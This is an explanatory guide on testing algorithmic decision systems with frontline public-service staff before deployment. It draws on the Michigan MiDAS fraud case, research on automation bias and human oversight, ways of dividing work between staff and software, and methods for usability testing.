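# Testing algorithmic decision systems with frontline staff before deployment in public services

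## What a human-in-the-loop pilot tests

Public bodies use software to help decide which families to investigate for neglect, what help to offer a job seeker and whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. An algorithmic decision system is software that scores, ranks, summarises, drafts or recommends in a case that a public body must decide, together with the procedure for using it. The definition includes the procedure because the same program has different effects depending on whether caseworkers must justify every disagreement with it. The final decision usually rests with frontline staff, the officials who handle individual cases, such as caseworkers, adjudicators, call screeners and social workers. A system has a human in the loop when one of these officials sees the algorithm's output and can change the result before it affects anyone. A pilot is the whole programme of tests with these staff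 before general deployment.

Systems differ in what they give the person who decides. Some give a score. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes one used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers choose which reports to investigate partly by looking at a prediction of how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Other systems rank cases, so a housing office might receive its waiting list sorted by estimated need. Some summarize the file, so a disability adjudicator might read one page instead of three hundred pages of medical records. Some draft documents, so a benefits officer might open a case and find the refusal letter already written. Others recommend a decision, as when a risk assessment recommends that a judge release a defendant before trial.

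How easily workers catch an error can depend on the type of output. A careful worker may notice that a wrong score does not match the case file. A summary that omits a decisive fact is harder to catch, because a worker who relies on it has no reason to open the page that contains the fact.

### Why accuracy on past data is not enough

Developers usually test a model by running it on old cases whose outcomes they know and counting how often it is right. That is worth doing, but it leaves out the person. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an algorithm recommends granting or refusing a benefit and is right in 90 cases out of 100. In one office the staff depart from its recommendation 15 times, in 5 cases where it was wrong and in 10 where it was right. In a second office they depart from it 8 times, and in 7 of those it was wrong. With only two possible outcomes the sum is short:

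correct decisions = correct recommendations + wrong ones that staff reversed − right ones that staff reversed

With the same software, the first office makes 85 correct decisions and the second makes 96. If staff in the first office would have made 88 correct decisions without the algorithm, then using it has made their decisions worse, even though it is more accurate than they are.

An override is a staff decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. Over-reliance means accepting the algorithm's wrong recommendations, as staff in the first office did 5 times, and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones, as they did 10 times. The baseline is the performance against which assisted work is compared, here the 88 correct decisions staff made unaided.

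An output can also change a decision without anyone accepting or rejecting it, and a count of overrides would not show this. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider, apparently without realising it.

### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's unemployment fraud system shows what can happen when nobody has compared a system's findings with the judgment of the staff who used to make them. In 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency brought in the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency wanted software that would make as many decisions in the claims process as possible without staff, according to Justia's summary of the appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

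According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and the benefits people had claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, to be answered within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If the claimant did not answer, the program found by default that she had deliberately lied. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant stated on the same form that she had not meant to give false information, because the program could not determine intent. It then issued notices demanding the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that sum. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, her tax refunds and then her wages went towards the debt. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top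 of $7,095 in benefits because she had not answered a questionnaire that she says she never saw.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. State reviewers then re-examined 22,427 of the cases and found no fraud in 20,965, which is the source of the often-quoted 93% error rate (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). That rate applies only to this subset. The full review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people who had received a penalty and had not appealed (MIRS News Service, *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, 2017). It reversed about 44,000 of those cases, or 70% (Associated Press, *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases*, 2017).

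The number of people falsely accused differs from the number of cases, and sources disagree on it. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) gives more than 34,000, while Michigan Public (2022) gives about 40,000. The higher figure seems the best one because it fits the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019), which reports that the state had by then paid refunds to nearly 40,000 residents.

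Part of the problem was the data. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and reported by Government Technology suggest that a fault in importing data into MiDAS often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed for a finding. Officials should have known about the fault more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions.

Any testing the agency did before launch failed to reveal these problems, but a small comparison with examiners' decisions probably would have. At a 93% error rate, a sample of twenty findings contains on average more than eighteen false ones. But the court notes that when staff made fraud findings in MiDAS, they applied the same decision rules as the software. Examiners who followed those rules in a trial would have agreed with the software nearly every time, so the comparison would have been informative only if they had decided the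 cases on their own reading of the file.

Involving staff did not reliably prevent wrong fraud accusations either. After its first review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned to cases that the computer had flagged but staff had later worked on, as it announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Four months later, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, apparently from the same group. That is far below the 93% in the first review, but the two groups held different cases, so the gap does not measure what the staff contributed. A reversal rate of almost half is also too high, whether or not staff worked on the cases.

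Michigan had considered a design with a human in the loop. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that advised the agency, suggested that MiDAS produce recommended decisions for an examiner to review. An examiner who agreed could proceed, while one who disagreed had to send the case to a manager for approval. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. This plan might well have worked better than what Michigan built. But it would have made agreeing with the system easier than disagreeing for examiners who were under pressure to find more fraud, and nobody could have predicted from the plan how often they would overrule it.

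### Green's case against assuming oversight

Michigan later passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies identified by computer. Rules of this type are common. Green, of the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that staff keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which broadly means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all other relevant information.

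He objects that all three approaches assume an ability that people have not been shown to have. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy with a token reviewer. Staff in many offices do have real discretion, but the evidence he gathers suggests that they use it badly. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Police in London, watching the output of a live facial recognition system, judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges have erred in the other direction, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants and so raising detention rates. He finds the stronger demands of "meaningful" oversight little better, because explanations of an algorithm's output can increase trust in it even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

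An agency normally adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own.

He also concludes that a rule treating the reviewer as the safeguard lets officials and vendors praise the algorithm when it works and blame the reviewer when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief said the investigation had failed, not the technology. But the department's leadership had chosen the technology, not the detective.

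Green would keep people in these decisions but have agencies presume that human oversight is ineffective until they have evidence that it works. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that people can oversee it for the decision in question, and that decisions improve when they use it. He proposes starting with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap and expose the worst breakdowns, and then running experiments with practitioners. When he wrote, no policy in his survey required such a test (the legal duties that now apply are covered under the decision to deploy).

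The best reply to Green is that human discretion has sometimes softened algorithmic errors. He reports one such case himself, an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of its mistakes. Much of his contrary evidence comes from laypeople in experiments, from courts and from the police, and an experienced call screener with a full case history may do better than any of them. This seems a fair objection to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but a much weaker one to the claim that an agency should first find out whether its own staff can. If staff in one county catch errors and judges elsewhere add new ones, a third agency cannot infer from either result what its own staff will do, so it has to test them.

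### Involvement before the moment of decision

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, favours a broad sense of human oversight over a narrow one for public benefits. In the narrow sense, a person works with the system on individual cases. They may approve or change a finished output, use the output as one aid among others, or supply information to a system that then decides. In the broader sense, people take part throughout the system's life. They start by examining how the benefits programme works at present and whether an algorithm suits the problem at all, and they stay involved through procurement, building and testing, the period before final approval, and monitoring in service.

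The report gives the example of an algorithm that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Caseworkers could correct each assessment by hand, but only as long as they remember to and have the time, so someone with authority over the system should fix the algorithm. Caseworkers are likely to notice the pattern but usually have little say over the agency's larger choices, so the report recommends that agencies change their internal processes to take into account what these staff notice. It also recommends involving benefit recipients, their advocates, and the developers, who may know software well but very little about benefits policy.

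Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban are less consistent on whether oversight works. Early on they state that it improves outcomes, citing Green, who argues nearly the opposite. They are closer to the evidence later, when they acknowledge that people struggle to judge algorithmic advice even after training and that existing research has not established which techniques suit benefits work.

A pilot needs frontline staff as both subjects and advisers. It measures how well they decide with the system's output in front of them, but they also know which facts the software lacks and which of its instructions busy staff won't follow. An agency that treats them only as subjects will learn that a trial went badly and have little idea why.

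### The order of a pilot

A pilot has four steps, and the order matters because each depends on the one before.

Staff and designers decide which parts of a case the algorithm will handle and which a person will. Green suggests starting with how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far rigorous tests justify trusting the algorithm. If the decision needs much judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone and the pilot ends there. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let it handle most of the work. In mixed cases, he would have people make the decision by default and add the algorithm only if research shows that it helps.

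The agency tests the interface by checking whether staff can find the output, read it correctly and record a disagreement. If it skips this step, a poor result in a later trial may only mean that staff misread the screen.

A trial is one controlled comparison within the pilot, usually of work done with and without the algorithm. A sandbox trial uses past or invented cases in a closed environment, so no real decision changes. Testers can also plant known mistakes in the algorithm's output, called seeded errors, to see whether staff notice them. In silent running, the algorithm works on live cases, but its output is hidden from the staff who decide them. This shows how the algorithm's results compare with staff decisions, but not how staff would react to seeing its output. A live pilot is a limited trial in which the output can affect real cases, so it should come last.

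Trials measure how long a case takes and the quality of the decision. They also check for missing knowledge, which is anything staff need to know about the tool or the rules they apply but don't, and for missing variables, which are facts relevant to the decision that are not among the algorithm's inputs. Training may supply missing knowledge, but it doesn't change the algorithm's inputs.

After the pilot, the agency decides whether to deploy the system, change it and test it again, or abandon it. Green would require the agency to publish its evidence and get approval from the public or an accountable body before deployment. He would also require a plan for monitoring how staff use the system afterwards, because judges' use of such tools has changed over time.

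## Dividing the work between staff and the algorithm

The first step of a pilot is to divide the job between people and machines, which engineers call function allocation. The division is much cheaper to change while the design is still on paper than after an agency has bought software built around it.

### Function allocation and levels of automation

The method goes back to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in 1951 edited a report on air traffic control for the United States government. It listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts at the right moment and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, doing repetitive work, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer could then give each function to whichever did it better.

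Parts of the list are out of date, since software now recognises many patterns and can store far more than a person can remember. A deeper weakness is that the list compares people and machines as if each worked alone. A caseworker who starts from a machine's summary reads the file differently from one who starts on page one, so the summary changes her task, even if the task is still called the same thing.

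*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes automation as a scale rather than a choice between person and machine. It divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The designer picks a level of automation for each stage. On the paper's ten-point scale for decisions, the computer offers no help at level 1 and suggests a single option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it acts alone.

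Michigan's MiDAS was highly automated in all four stages, from collecting the wage data to sending the demand. The agency's consultants had suggested a design that would have automated the first two stages just as heavily, but the decision only to about level 5.

Parasuraman and his co-authors told designers to judge a level of automation first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action come next. In a benefits office, those consequences vary greatly between stages. A wrong refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent, whereas fetching the wrong document wastes a few minutes.

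### From shadowing to a list of tasks

An agency begins by shadowing staff on real cases, as a team did with adjudicators in Colorado (described under the design of the trial). Observers sit beside caseworkers from when they open a file to the decision letter. They note which records the caseworkers open, whom they call and where they get stuck.

A Danish study suggests that asking staff which tasks they would hand over to an algorithm, though quicker, can produce misleading answers. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, describe a workshop with about 35 caseworkers from several public services. The caseworkers discussed an invented job seeker, aged 40, with arthritis and early signs of depression, then voted on whether an algorithm should make, advise on or have no part in four decisions in the case.

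Requesting medical records seemed the easiest decision to hand over to the algorithm. Nine caseworkers would have let it decide, 14 wanted its advice and nobody wanted to keep it out. Caseworkers disagreed most about moving the job seeker to a less demanding internship, where 7 of 21 wanted no algorithm at all. On the other two decisions, starting and continuing an internship, nearly everyone wanted advice and nobody wanted the algorithm to decide.

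The researchers then interviewed job placement caseworkers and watched them meet clients, and found that the decision was harder than it had seemed. One caseworker had a client about to leave a psychiatric hospital. In some such cases, doctors are still working out the diagnosis, so it is unclear what a record would show. Someone who lost a job because the company shrank may have no medical problem worth documenting. Some job seekers also take the request for a record as a sign of distrust, which damages a relationship the caseworker needs. Flügge and colleagues conclude that caseworkers, too, risk oversimplifying their decisions when they think about them in the abstract. Only nine or ten people at the workshop had worked in job centres, which may partly explain why the vote differed from what the researchers found later. Either way, an agency that followed the vote might well have automated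 the wrong task.

After the shadowing, designers and staff break the job into tasks small enough to assign, such as "check the leaving date against payroll" rather than "process the claim". For each task they record the data it uses, how much judgement it takes, whether it requires contact with the person and whether the law reserves it for an official. Part of the list might look like this for an invented unemployment claim by a woman who resigned after her employer cut her hours.

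| Task | Data | Judgement | Contact with claimant | Legal authority | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match claim to payroll | Claim form, payroll | Very little | None | Any clerk | Algorithm |
| Request missing papers | Document list | Some, over timing | Letter or call | Any clerk | Algorithm drafts, officer sends |
| Summarise both sides' statements | Statements | Some, over what matters | None | Any clerk | Algorithm drafts, officer checks the originals |
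| Ask why she resigned | Her answers | A lot | Essential | Duty to hear her | Officer |
| Decide whether her reason is good enough | Whole file | A lot | Possibly a second call | Official only | Officer |
| Calculate weekly payment | Payroll | None | None | Any clerk | Algorithm |

If the law requires an official to make a finding, that task has to stay with the official, however accurate the software is.

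The list should also show who else takes part in a task. Danish case systems record a decision as the work of one caseworker, but that caseworker relies on notes from colleagues, doctors and other departments, and often asks a colleague's opinion. One workshop participant worried that a system giving the kind of advice colleagues give would leave people with less reason to talk to each other. A list drawn up from the case system alone would omit these conversations, so its readers would not see that they could be lost.

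### Tasks that hide a judgement

Flügge and colleagues cite Young, who ties automation to discretion much as Green does, but would still use software for modest purposes, such as producing new data, in tasks that require a lot of discretion. This seems a sensible place to start, but it works only if the agency knows how much discretion a task involves.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that turned out to be less clerical than it looked. The researchers worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. Most of its families have a service plan listing activities, such as learning to control anger, and caseworkers write a note about each contact. The researchers asked Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, whether each note showed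 work on a planned activity. One researcher also read about 6,000 notes from 100 cases and answered the same question, consulting two colleagues from the agency about doubtful notes.

The model and the reader agreed on 80% of notes in the shortest cases and about 73% in the longer ones. Two people guessing at random would also agree quite often, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

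kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 for cases that lasted up to 145 days, 0.40 for those between 233 and 387 days, and 0.47 for longer ones. In the group with the lowest kappa, the model marked as relevant 47% of the notes the reader had judged irrelevant.

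Some of the errors had technical causes. The researchers had removed names to protect families, so the model could not identify which parent a note was about. It also did not recognise the initials of a local hospital. Llama 3.1 at this size is small by 2026 standards, and a stronger model would probably make fewer of these errors.

Other errors would be harder to fix with a better model. One plan called for the agency to engage the parents with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating instead. The researchers' colleagues at the agency thought managers might not count this as progress, because mediation isn't part of the job. They thought it could also count, because caseworkers often build trust by doing more than their job requires. Until the agency decides whether it counts, there is no correct answer for the model to predict. Plans also went out of date in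 long cases, for instance when a parent came under house arrest and could no longer make the planned visits. An agency could reasonably let a model find the notes that mention an activity and leave caseworkers to judge whether the family is making progress.

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues (2025) used real records to test how language models prioritise homeless people for help. The priorities changed when the same model ran again, differed between models and departed from official scoring systems. When the models compared people two at a time, their choices broadly resembled those of laypeople, so they were not random. But a housing office needs a whole list, and it would struggle to justify placing someone at the bottom if another run would have put them in the middle. An agency can check for this inconsistency at the design stage by giving the model the same fifty past cases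 several times. If the order keeps changing, staff should do the ranking.

### Writing down who acts when the two disagree

The last column of the task list covers only cases that go smoothly. For each shared task, the agency also has to write down whose view prevails when the officer and the algorithm disagree, who else must approve and how quickly, and what happens to the person in the meantime. A claimant whose payments stop during a disagreement is harmed even if the officer turns out to be right.

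For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months with a child welfare agency in the American Midwest, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. State rules required the agency to complete a checklist on the risk of sex trafficking for foster children over ten. Under a rigid rule, three "at-risk" answers, or one from a more serious category, obliged the team to refer the child to a specialist unit.

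One case manager said the checklist had led colleagues to suspect a teenage girl's long-term boyfriend of being a pimp. The case manager knew the girl and thought a referral was unnecessary. Being referred would also have given the girl a new case manager, ending a relationship of trust that the first case manager saw as protecting her. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees said the checklist missed context, and a supervisor in the specialist unit complained of a large number of needless referrals.

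A strict rule might still be right, because missing a trafficked child is a terrible error and a confident caseworker can be wrong. Interviews cannot show how many of the unwanted referrals were warranted. But the rule did not take account of what the case manager knew. An obvious alternative to test would have been a quick second opinion from the specialist unit, without transferring the case.

Staff who cannot disagree openly may do so through the data they enter. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, report on two years of fieldwork, much of it about a 104-item questionnaire on a foster child's needs and strengths. Its designers meant it for sharing information for care planning. The state's algorithm also uses the answers to choose the level of foster home and set the foster parents' payment.

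Staff often made the decision themselves and then adjusted the information they gave the algorithm, which was supposed to decide. The payment falls as the child improves, so caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to keep good placements from collapsing. New staff learned from experienced ones how to do this without attracting attention. When the algorithm called for a residential centre and none had a place, staff changed the scores to fit the placement they could get.

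The scores therefore stopped reflecting the children's needs, and anyone who later trains or tests an algorithm on those scores will be using distorted data. An agency can reduce the problem by giving staff an override they can use openly. While shadowing staff, it should also ask which fields they already adjust and why.

### Four ways to combine the judgements

Where both the officer and the algorithm can judge a case, the agency has to choose the order in which they do so.

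If the algorithm goes first, the officer sees its output before forming her own view. This is usually the fastest arrangement and the most prone to automation bias, because she has no judgment of her own to compare with the output. It suits tasks that are much quicker to check than to do, such as finding a missing signature.

When staff judgement comes first, the officer records a provisional decision, then sees the algorithm's output and may revise the decision. This takes as long as a full unaided decision, plus the time to reconsider. The officer's judgement is more independent, and the agency has a record of every change, so it can see whether the algorithm is improving decisions. The arrangement fails if busy officers enter a careless first answer just to reach the output.

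With the algorithm as second reader, the officer decides and the software checks her decision in the background. A colleague looks at the case only if the two disagree. The name comes from breast screening, where two radiologists read the same scan. Its value depends heavily on whether the officer and the algorithm make different mistakes. Take the invented office from the previous section, where staff alone get 88 decisions in 100 right and the algorithm gets 90. If their mistakes are unrelated:

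both wrong = 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2%

exactly one wrong = 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 19.6%

About 20 cases in 100 go to the colleague. On the generous assumption that the colleague always picks the right answer, the office gets 98.8% of its decisions right. Suppose instead that officers and the algorithm make the same mistake in 8 of every 100 cases because both trust the same faulty payroll data. They then disagree in only 6 cases, the 8 shared mistakes go unnoticed, and the office gets at most 92% of its decisions right.

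Under the remaining arrangement, the software decides only the clear cases, without human involvement, and passes the rest to staff. An agency can limit the danger by allowing the software to grant claims but never to refuse them. Wrong grants would still cost public money, but the software could not harm people by wrongly refusing their claims. People refused wrongly may not appeal, as many of those MiDAS accused did not.

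An agency can divide work between staff and the algorithm differently for different tasks in the same case. The division determines what a trial has to compare, so the agency should put it in writing before the trial begins.

### What clearing the easy cases saves

Managers tend to like automatic handling of clear cases because it promises large savings, but the savings are smaller than they look. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims that take staff an average of 20 minutes each, and a tool clears the 600 easiest without staff. If those claims took 10 minutes each and the other 400 take 35, the tool handles 60% of the claims but saves only 30% of staff time.

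time before = 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 minutes

time saved = 600 × 10 = 6,000 minutes

time remaining = 400 × 35 = 14,000 minutes

The tool clears 60% of claims but saves only 30% of staff time. A manager who cut staff by 60% would have 8,000 minutes of staff time for 14,000 minutes of work.

Workloads also need to change when only the hard claims reach staff. An officer with seven hours a day for claims used to finish 21 of them. She can now finish 12, because each takes 35 minutes. If her target stays at 21, she has only 20 minutes for each claim, and she will probably cut back first on checking the algorithm's output carefully.

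The 30% saving is close to a best case. If staff spot-check one in ten of the cleared claims at 10 minutes each, the checks take 600 minutes and the saving falls to 27%. If the tool adds 15 minutes to each remaining claim, perhaps because officers must read and answer its reasons for not clearing the claim, the saving disappears. Work can also move to another team, as it did when the trafficking checklist sent more children to the specialist unit. New officers also lose the simple claims they would have learned from.

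Alternatively, a tool could gather records for the 400 hard claims. If it saved 15 minutes on each, it would also save 6,000 minutes, and staff would still decide all 1,000 claims. Whether this is feasible depends on how staff spend the 35 minutes, which shadowing should reveal.

### Tracking a case instead of predicting its outcome

The agency that Saxena and colleagues studied also had a tool that most of the staff interviewed liked, called the Seven Essential Ingredients, or 7ei. A team uses it to score a child and the caregivers in seven areas, including the child's relationships and ability to regulate emotions. Supervisors follow the scores over time, and the team discusses what to do next. The tool does not predict an outcome for the child. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 appreciated the open discussion it allowed and 18 liked being able to focus on what mattered most in a case.

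The evidence is too thin to conclude that public agencies should build tools that track and avoid tools that predict. Another tool at the same agency tracked each child's progress towards a permanent home, and staff found little use for it, mainly because its definitions of a "good", "fair" or "poor" placement were vague. The agency had developed 7ei itself, while the trafficking checklist came from the state, so some of the difference in popularity may reflect who chose the tool. 7ei is also closer to a structured meeting with a score sheet than to most of what vendors sell as AI.

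Eleven interviewees said that the algorithm added tasks to an already heavy workload. Saxena and Guha report that, to make it useful, the agency provided continuing training, specialist supervision, dedicated meetings, and one person per team who knew the scoring rules. The meetings gave new caseworkers regular access to experienced colleagues, which might have helped them even without the scores.

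The comparison supports the narrower claim that a tool can keep a case's history in order while the team decides what it means. Staff seem to accept this division readily. The agency's leaders also declined to merge the seven scores into a single index because they expected people to manipulate it. The exaggerated answers on the foster care questionnaire suggest this concern was justified.

### Whether to build, and who has a say

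A finished task list may show that no task suits the software, or that the task that suits it saves almost nothing. Agencies rarely leave themselves room to act on such a finding. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) is meant to give them that room, with 132 questions to discuss before committing to a tool. The researchers developed the questions over eight months with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. The questions cover goals, law and society, data, and governance. One is what problems the tool would create elsewhere if it worked perfectly.

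An agency using the guidebook appoints a facilitator, holds workshops and writes a report with a recommendation, which can be to stop. The report must list the main arguments against the recommendation, and the agency should publish it. The designers first wanted participants to reach a consensus but dropped the idea when participants called it impractical.

One developer's experience shows why the option to stop matters. Leaders had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The developer expected the model to generate more referrals than anyone could investigate, and thought leaders had proposed it largely because it sounded exciting. Discussing the task list would have raised the problem before anyone built a model. It is not known whether the guidebook makes such discussions more likely, because Kawakami and colleagues published it before testing it in practice.

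Inviting staff into these discussions also creates problems, because staff have interests to protect, including their jobs and habits. An analyst told the researchers that workers may fear a tool will replace them even when the agency has no such plan. The Danish caseworkers liked the idea of an algorithm that would help them persuade managers to pay for medical reports, or job seekers to accept an internship. That is understandable, but helping caseworkers persuade people doesn't necessarily improve their decisions.

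Staff have their own interests, so the agency should check what they say against the cases observed in shadowing. It should still include them, since leaders and developers have interests too. Staff know their work best and should have a strong say in how the task list describes it. They should also be able to delay an assignment they consider unworkable until someone has tested it, but they should not decide alone whether the agency builds the tool.

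Agencies often consult frontline workers too late to change anything. According to Kawakami and colleagues, agencies may involve these workers meaningfully only once they are implementing or piloting a tool. By then the team has invested in its idea, and fixing a basic fault may mean redesigning the tool. Leaders and developers have also taken workers' objections as a sign that the workers don't understand the tool. Staff therefore need to be involved before procurement, with the power to recommend against building the tool and a right to a written answer from whoever overrules them.

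Staff also need conditions in which they will speak up. One frontline worker wanted attendance at meetings to be compulsory, because otherwise busy colleagues would skip them and only a self-selected group would come. The same worker thought many social workers avoid confrontation and would be more comfortable if they first met without managers and wrote down their concerns. An agency can do both by requiring everyone to attend a staff-only session during working hours, then sending representatives to the joint meeting with the written list of concerns.

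The hardest objection to answer is that staff cannot speak for the people whose cases they decide. Only caseworkers took part in the Danish vote on medical records, not the job seekers who might have felt distrusted. The guidebook drew on community advocates, but its workshops are for agency employees, and the public is involved mainly once there is a report to comment on. The advocates asked for payment, a choice of ways to contribute, and updates on what the agency did with their advice. One agency leader admitted that the "community" her agency had been consulting was not necessarily the people its decisions affected.

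An agency should therefore recruit people with recent experience of the decision, such as claimants it has refused or families whose cases it has closed, and involve them before the task list is final. They should have authority over questions that staff can't judge for them, especially which errors do the most harm and which tasks need a conversation. If claimants say that nobody should be refused without first speaking to an officer, the designers add that conversation to the list as a requirement of the task and decide again how to assign it.

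## Testing whether staff can use the interface

Small details of the screen officers work on can change their decisions. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) studies software that reads a patient's online request to a British family doctor's practice and suggests which team should respond, by what means and how soon. To prepare for the suggestions, the developer replaced eight urgency labels based on time, such as "24-hour" and "2-week", with "urgent", "soon" and "routine". Each old label had a set equivalent among the new ones, so the proportion of requests at each level of urgency should have stayed about the same. The proportions shifted significantly, even though no algorithm was advising anyone yet.

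If an agency changes its interface labels and switches on an algorithm on the same day, it can't tell which change altered its decisions. It should therefore settle the interface before the trial begins. Four methods help, and agencies usually start with the cheapest.

### Inspecting the screen without users

In a heuristic evaluation, a few usability specialists each check the interface alone against a list of established design principles, or heuristics. For example, people should be able to undo a mistake, and the same word should always mean the same thing. Each specialist writes down every breach they find, where it occurs and how serious it seems, and the agency merges the lists. A specialist might report that "Confirm" accepts the recommendation on one screen but only saves the notes on another.

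The number of problems an inspection finds depends heavily on who does the inspecting. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) reports on a telephone banking system that three groups inspected. On average, a single non-specialist found 22% of the known problems, a usability specialist 41%, and a usability specialist who also knew that kind of interface 60%. Few agencies will find a usability specialist who also knows casework software, but pairing a specialist with an experienced officer is a reasonable substitute.

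In a cognitive walkthrough, the designers write down the correct sequence of actions for one task, then answer four questions about a new user for each action. Would she know that she needs to do this? Would she notice the control for it? Would she realise that the control does what she wants? Afterwards, would she see that it had worked? The designers list every "no" with the reason. Suppose an officer wants to reject a recommended refusal and the button for doing so is labelled "Return to queue". She would notice the button but probably not guess what it does. If the screen then jumps to the next case, she can't tell whether the refusal letter has gone out.

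Both methods take days rather than weeks, but they rely on guesses about how officers work. An inspector can spot a vague label but may not know that officers keep two other systems open and copy names between them.

### Listening to officers as they work

In a think-aloud session, a researcher gives an officer a realistic case and asks her to say what she is looking at, what she expects and what confuses her. The researcher helps only if she is completely stuck, and notes each point where she hesitates or goes wrong. The result is a list of problems and their causes. For example, if an officer says "I'll leave this box empty, it's for the manager", the researcher learns why she made the error, while a log of her clicks would record only that she left the box empty.

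The test cases should be as untidy as real ones, with missing documents or conflicting dates, and some should include a wrong recommendation from the system. Talking while they work slows people down and may make them more careful, so timings from these sessions are of little use.

Published usability tests from public agencies seem to be rare. The closest recent example, *PeerCoPilot* (2025), comes from a mental health organisation whose peer specialists support its service users. Researchers demonstrated an assistant built on a language model, gave the specialists a scenario and asked them to think aloud while using the assistant. Each specialist tried both the assistant and GPT-4o mini, a general model given only a one-sentence instruction. The researchers labelled the two tools "Option A" and "Option B", which made it harder for the specialists to favour the new one out of politeness.

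Both options had the same screens, however, so the sessions compared answers rather than interfaces. Because the tool was demonstrated, the sessions also couldn't show whether a newcomer could use it without help. An agency testing an interface should keep the algorithm's output the same and vary the screen, and it should demonstrate the tool only if every officer will later get the same demonstration.

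The staff who test the interface should come from several offices. The developer that Wilson and colleagues studied had learned from a few keen practices with many online requests, where doctors took turns on a central triage team. Other practices gave triage to staff with some clinical training, or to administrators supervised by clinicians. The developer had built a fast screen for the doctors and hadn't fully anticipated what these other staff needed. Its deadlines had also left little time to test the newest features with users. In some practices, the evaluators struggled to find anyone using the new screens.

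### How many testers to recruit

If each tester has a chance p of meeting a given problem, the chance that all n testers miss it is (1 − p)^n. This gives a simple estimate:

share of problems found = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nielsen and Landauer fitted this formula to results from 11 studies and found an average p of 0.31. At that average, five testers would find about 84% of the problems, which is the source of the popular advice to test with five people. But p varied widely, and was only 0.12 for a set of office programs that included a spreadsheet and a word processor. Fifteen people found 145 problems in those programs, and 76 of them were each found by only one person. Casework software is probably more like these programs than like a simple calendar, so agencies should plan for a low p.

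| Chance that one tester meets the problem | 5 testers | 15 testers | 30 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 54% | 79% |

The formula also overestimates the share of problems found when some are much easier to find than others. If half the problems have a p of 0.52 and half have a p of 0.10, the average is still 0.31, but five testers find only 69% of them because they keep running into the same easy ones. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* makes the more careful claim that five testers find about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks tested.

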